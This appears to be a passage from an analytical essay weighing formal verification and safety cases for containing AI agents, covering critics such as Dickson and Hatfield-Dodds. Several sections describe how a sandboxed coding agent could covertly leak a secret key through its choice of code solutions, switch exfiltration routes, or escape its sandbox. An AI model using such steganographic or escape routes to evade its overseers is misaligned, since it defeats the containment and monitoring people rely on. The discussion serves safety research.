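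According to its *Safeguarded AI* page, ARIA has shifted the programme's focus to tools and cybersecurity because of the rapid advance of frontier AI. Dalrymple, who launched the programme, is now its technical advisor. The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* describes the planned main product as an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to produce formally verified artifacts.

ARIA has moved its effort to software, where usable specifications already exist. This brings the programme much closer to the narrow proofs in earlier sections. ARIA still funds scientific modelling and applications in industry, so the move isn't an admission that world models don't work.

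### Does a proof remove real doubt?

Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, answers the agenda's critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) and quotes at length from Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*.

Dickson objects that a proof is about a simplified and uncertain representation of the world. His example is the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers had a guarantee that bugs in the code would not make the onboard software fail, but no guarantee that the landing would succeed or that the computer would not short-circuit. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem, which is that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

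Ammann replies that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model might give only an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature. If a model allows everything the real system can do, and perhaps more, then any property that holds for everything the model allows also holds for the real system. Engineers call such a model a sound overapproximation. The hypervisor proofs treat the agent this way by allowing its machine to run any software, so nobody has to predict what the agent will do.

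Overapproximation is harder for the parts of the world that someone has to describe in detail. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for a model that may be wrong. If the chance of an error is at most ε per step, a property proved for *n* steps holds in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an ε of 1 in 10,000 and 3,000 coding tasks, this is only 74%. To meet the coding agent's target of 1 in 10,000 over three months, ε would have to be about 1 in 30 million. A company could not show that by testing, so it would need other grounds for trusting the model, such as detailed knowledge of the hardware's design.

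Ammann would add a runtime monitor that compares events with the model and switches to a cautious backup system when they diverge. In one such design, the verifier only has to show that the system will stay recoverable for the next two steps. This would suit most of the coding agent's edits, which the company can undo, but not uploads, because the company can't take back a leaked password.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the paper took shape and could have become a co-author, is unconvinced. In a comment on Ammann's reply, he says runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but would be pointless if people really had a guarantee. He is right about the word "guarantee", which suggests that nothing more is needed. Combining proof with monitoring still makes sense, since the proof covers what the model includes and the monitor checks for what the model leaves out. Another commenter,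 who works on the agenda, sees the agenda as one layer of defence among several, and so thinks "guaranteed safe" is a misnomer.

The premise is easier to defend for the narrow proofs. They remove the doubt about untested cases, and that doubt is sometimes justified. A proof about the proxy might have ruled out the flaw behind one of the July 2026 isolation failures, but not the misconfiguration behind the other.

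A proof can also reduce the need to trust the developer. Ammann points out that rival companies or governments could check a proof for themselves, for example that a training run used no more than an agreed amount of computing power. They would need far more of the developer's confidential information to check a red team's results. Dickson asks how they would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, which works only if they can also trust the hardware.

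### Do the specifiable properties matter?

Dickson does not expect provably safe DNA synthesisers, strong guarantees that drones will never harm people, or chatbots proven never to misinform. He concludes that proofs that people will not lose control of AI are even less likely.

The agenda's supporters give two different replies about DNA. In one, Ammann suggests modelling how each protein of a virus interacts with each protein on the surface of human cells, and treating the virus as safe only if none of its proteins could help it enter a cell. This would wrongly rule out some useful gene therapies.

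Steve Omohundro, another of Dalrymple's co-authors, says in a comment on the same reply that a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences, and the proof would show that the machine makes nothing else. He says he never proposed to calculate which sequences are harmful. The coding agent's gateway also relies on an approved list, so in both cases the protection depends on how well people choose the list.

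Ammann concedes that her approach is poorly suited to chatbots and to problems that depend on what individual people do. She thinks it suits areas such as power grids and supply chains, where the science is solid and the behaviour isn't chaotic. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates discuss well-understood, closed domains when arguing that the approach is feasible, but all near-future AI when arguing that it is important. He adds that these are often different advocates.

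That objection is strong against the agenda as a general answer to AI risk, but weaker against a verified sandbox, which is a closed domain even when the AI inside it is a general-purpose model.

But a useful sandbox has to release some of the AI's work, which can carry hidden messages. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the AI's answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give the answer or withhold it, which conveys at most one bit. If *k* answers are acceptable, the AI can choose among them or withhold an answer, which conveys at most log₂(*k* + 1) bits.

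Code almost never has a single correct form. If a task has about a million acceptable solutions, the choice of solution can carry 20 bits. If the company publishes the code an agent writes, the agent could leak a 256-bit key over 13 tasks without breaking any rule about files or addresses. One commenter asks what share of economically valuable work allows a proof of uniqueness. For software, the share is probably tiny.

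A more basic difficulty is deciding what the specification should be about. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026) argues that people who apply safety engineering to advanced AI immediately run into unsolved scientific problems. He identifies these with the problems of agent foundations, which studies what agents are and how they reason. Long is a doctoral student with the safety engineers at York, so he knows the methods he is questioning.

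Safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the system. If the boundary is too small, Long explains, the safety case misses some risks the designer is responsible for, and if it is too big, the designer has to answer for things outside their control. Engineers then state the conditions in which the system will operate, usually considering its intended use rather than attacks on it.

The coding agent makes it hard to draw the boundary and list the conditions. If the boundary contains only the agent's machine and the gateway, it leaves out the products the company ships, in which the agent might hide a secret key. The company can't control what happens inside a boundary wide enough to include every customer who runs those products. An agent that searches for flaws may also create conditions that its designers never listed.

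Harm is just as hard to define. Feakins and colleagues note that Clymer and colleagues define catastrophes as events that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths, and ask whether a badly specified goal is a hazard only when it could do that much damage, and who decides. A proof about file permissions doesn't require an answer because harm isn't part of its specification, but the safety case does, since it has to explain why those permissions matter.

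### Does the remaining risk dominate?

Even a proof about an important property may remove only a small part of the risk. Suppose an agent has five equally likely ways to leak a secret. A proof that rules out one of them removes at most a fifth of the risk.

Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research in which a training method reduced scheming, a model's covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. If a similar method reduced the coding agent's leak attempts by the same factor, it would cut the risk on all five routes by about 90%. The evidence for the training method is much weaker than the proof, because a model may behave differently outside the tests, but the method could still reduce the total risk more.

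An agent that wants to leak something can also switch routes. If one is closed and it tries the other four, the total risk may hardly fall. Omohundro argues, in his comment on Ammann's reply, that powerful AI systems are likely to find every vulnerability, so a complex system without a proof of safety is very likely to be unsafe. If he is right, partial proofs are also unlikely to make a system safe, because the agent could exploit any flaw they don't cover.

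The best answer to this objection is that some proofs make the remaining risk easier to manage. If a verified hypervisor forces all the agent's traffic through one gateway, the company can concentrate its monitoring and red-teaming there instead of dividing them among five routes, because the isolation proof shows that the other four are closed. A proof about a single file-access rule doesn't help in this way if there are many other ways to reach the same file.

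Ammann defends her approach more generally by arguing that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that she at least writes hers down. She presents the approach as one part of a portfolio and limits it to AI systems that are too dangerous to use without containment but cannot discover and exploit new physical principles. For more capable systems, the remaining risk would include whatever the hardware model leaves out.

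Feakins and colleagues would look for the remaining risk much earlier in a system's life. They object to separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. In their example, a model might help someone build biological or other weapons of mass destruction. The developer can't remove all the dangerous knowledge from the training data, so it trains the model to refuse. That training is imperfect, so the developer adds another safeguard. At the end, a named "risk owner" either accepts the remaining risk or pays for more work.

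A proof would be one more safeguard in that sequence. The safety case for the coding agent could include the gateway theorem, a statement that leaks through approved sites remain possible, and the name of the person who accepts that risk.

### What proofs cost now

Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that strong guarantees about even fairly simple properties of software needed a great deal of highly specialised work, but they expected AI to take over much of it. Ammann noted that success rates on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

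AI has since gone far beyond that benchmark. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). A 76,000-line version followed within the week, and Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) confirmed it by computer.

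Dalrymple and colleagues note that a few hundred lines of human-written code can be enough to check a proof of any length, so nobody has to read 17 million lines to trust the result. But people do have to read the statement that it proves. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line: every zero of the zeta function, apart from those at the negative even integers, has real part ½. Mathematicians have long agreed on what that means, but no company has an equally clear statement of "the agent does not leak secrets".

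In a passage that Ammann quotes, Dickson accepts that AI will help prove theorems but says many of the greatest challenges arise earlier, in modelling and specification. Recent experience supports him. In three cases, the computer checked the logic correctly, and the mistake was in what people or AI agents had asked it to check. Ebner's proof about a JavaScript engine left out the processor's instruction cache, Moon and Varshney's pipeline accepted a rule about an empty list, and Blain asked a solver a question that had only one possible answer.

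Specification therefore now looks like the harder part, at least for software. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could help with this too, by criticising a draft specification or finding cases in which two candidate specifications conflict. Ammann wants people to be able to audit every part of the result, since a mistaken or misaligned assistant could otherwise introduce an error that nobody notices. The main demand is then on experts' reading time, which AI agents can't reduce as easily as proving time. Reviewing Tether's seven invariants might take an afternoon, though the labels and exemptions behind them would take longer.

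Dickson also warned that if the approach needs superintelligent AI to help with modelling and specification, that help will come too late. It is not yet clear whether he was right. AI already gives useful help with software, but this help arrived at about the same time as models that can break out of their sandboxes. There is much less sign of useful help with specifications about people or society.

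If proofs become easier to write, that also changes what a regulator can reasonably ask for. British safety regulation requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that a risk owner may stop when the cost of reducing the risk further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A company could easily defend going without a proof when writing one took years of expert work, but this is harder to defend if AI agents can write it in four weeks, as they did for Ebner.

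Making proofs easier to produce also suits the approach Feakins and colleagues recommend, in which the safety case changes along with the system. A company could prove its gateway correct again after every update, instead of freezing the code to avoid redoing a difficult proof.

The other drawback is lost work, which better provers don't reduce. CaMeL completed about a third as many tasks with its policies on as with them off, because the policies forbade steps that the tasks needed. A sound overapproximation also blocks useful work, since it rejects some safe actions along with the dangerous ones. Only more precise specifications and models can recover that work, and they take expert time, which is now scarce.

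### Undue credit

Feakins and colleagues warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that approves a system without examining it. A theorem could make this worse because it looks conclusive, and few of the people who approve a deployment can judge what it covers.

They also criticise a published template for AI safety cases in which the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no argument in between. A developer with a proof may be tempted to take the same shortcut, writing "formally verified" beside "secure" and leaving out the steps that connect them. Lu and colleagues came close to this when they described ClawLess as enforcing formally verified policies, although nobody had verified the enforcement.

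Giving a proof too much credit can do more harm than the proof does good. Suppose flaws in the gateway's code account for 10% of the risk of a leak, and a proof removes that 10%. If the company then relaxes its monitoring and the remaining risk grows by more than about 11%, the risk rises overall. This seems realistic because monitoring costs money every day, and a manager who has just paid for a proof may want to cut that expense. None of these critics measures how often companies relax monitoring after a proof.

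Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects to AI safety cases altogether. Feakins and colleagues report his view that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They reply that a good safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout a system's development.

Clymer and colleagues suggested that reviewers also read a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, saying that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases and that authorities including the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. OpenAI's written dissent has a similar purpose but does not replace the safety case, so it avoids part of that objection.

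A dissenter could test a partial proof more specifically by asking a red team to cause the harm while the theorem stays true. For the coding agent's gateway, the red team could post a secret file on the approved code-hosting site or hide a key in a product. If the red team succeeds quickly, the theorem should carry little weight in the case's top claim until another control covers those routes.
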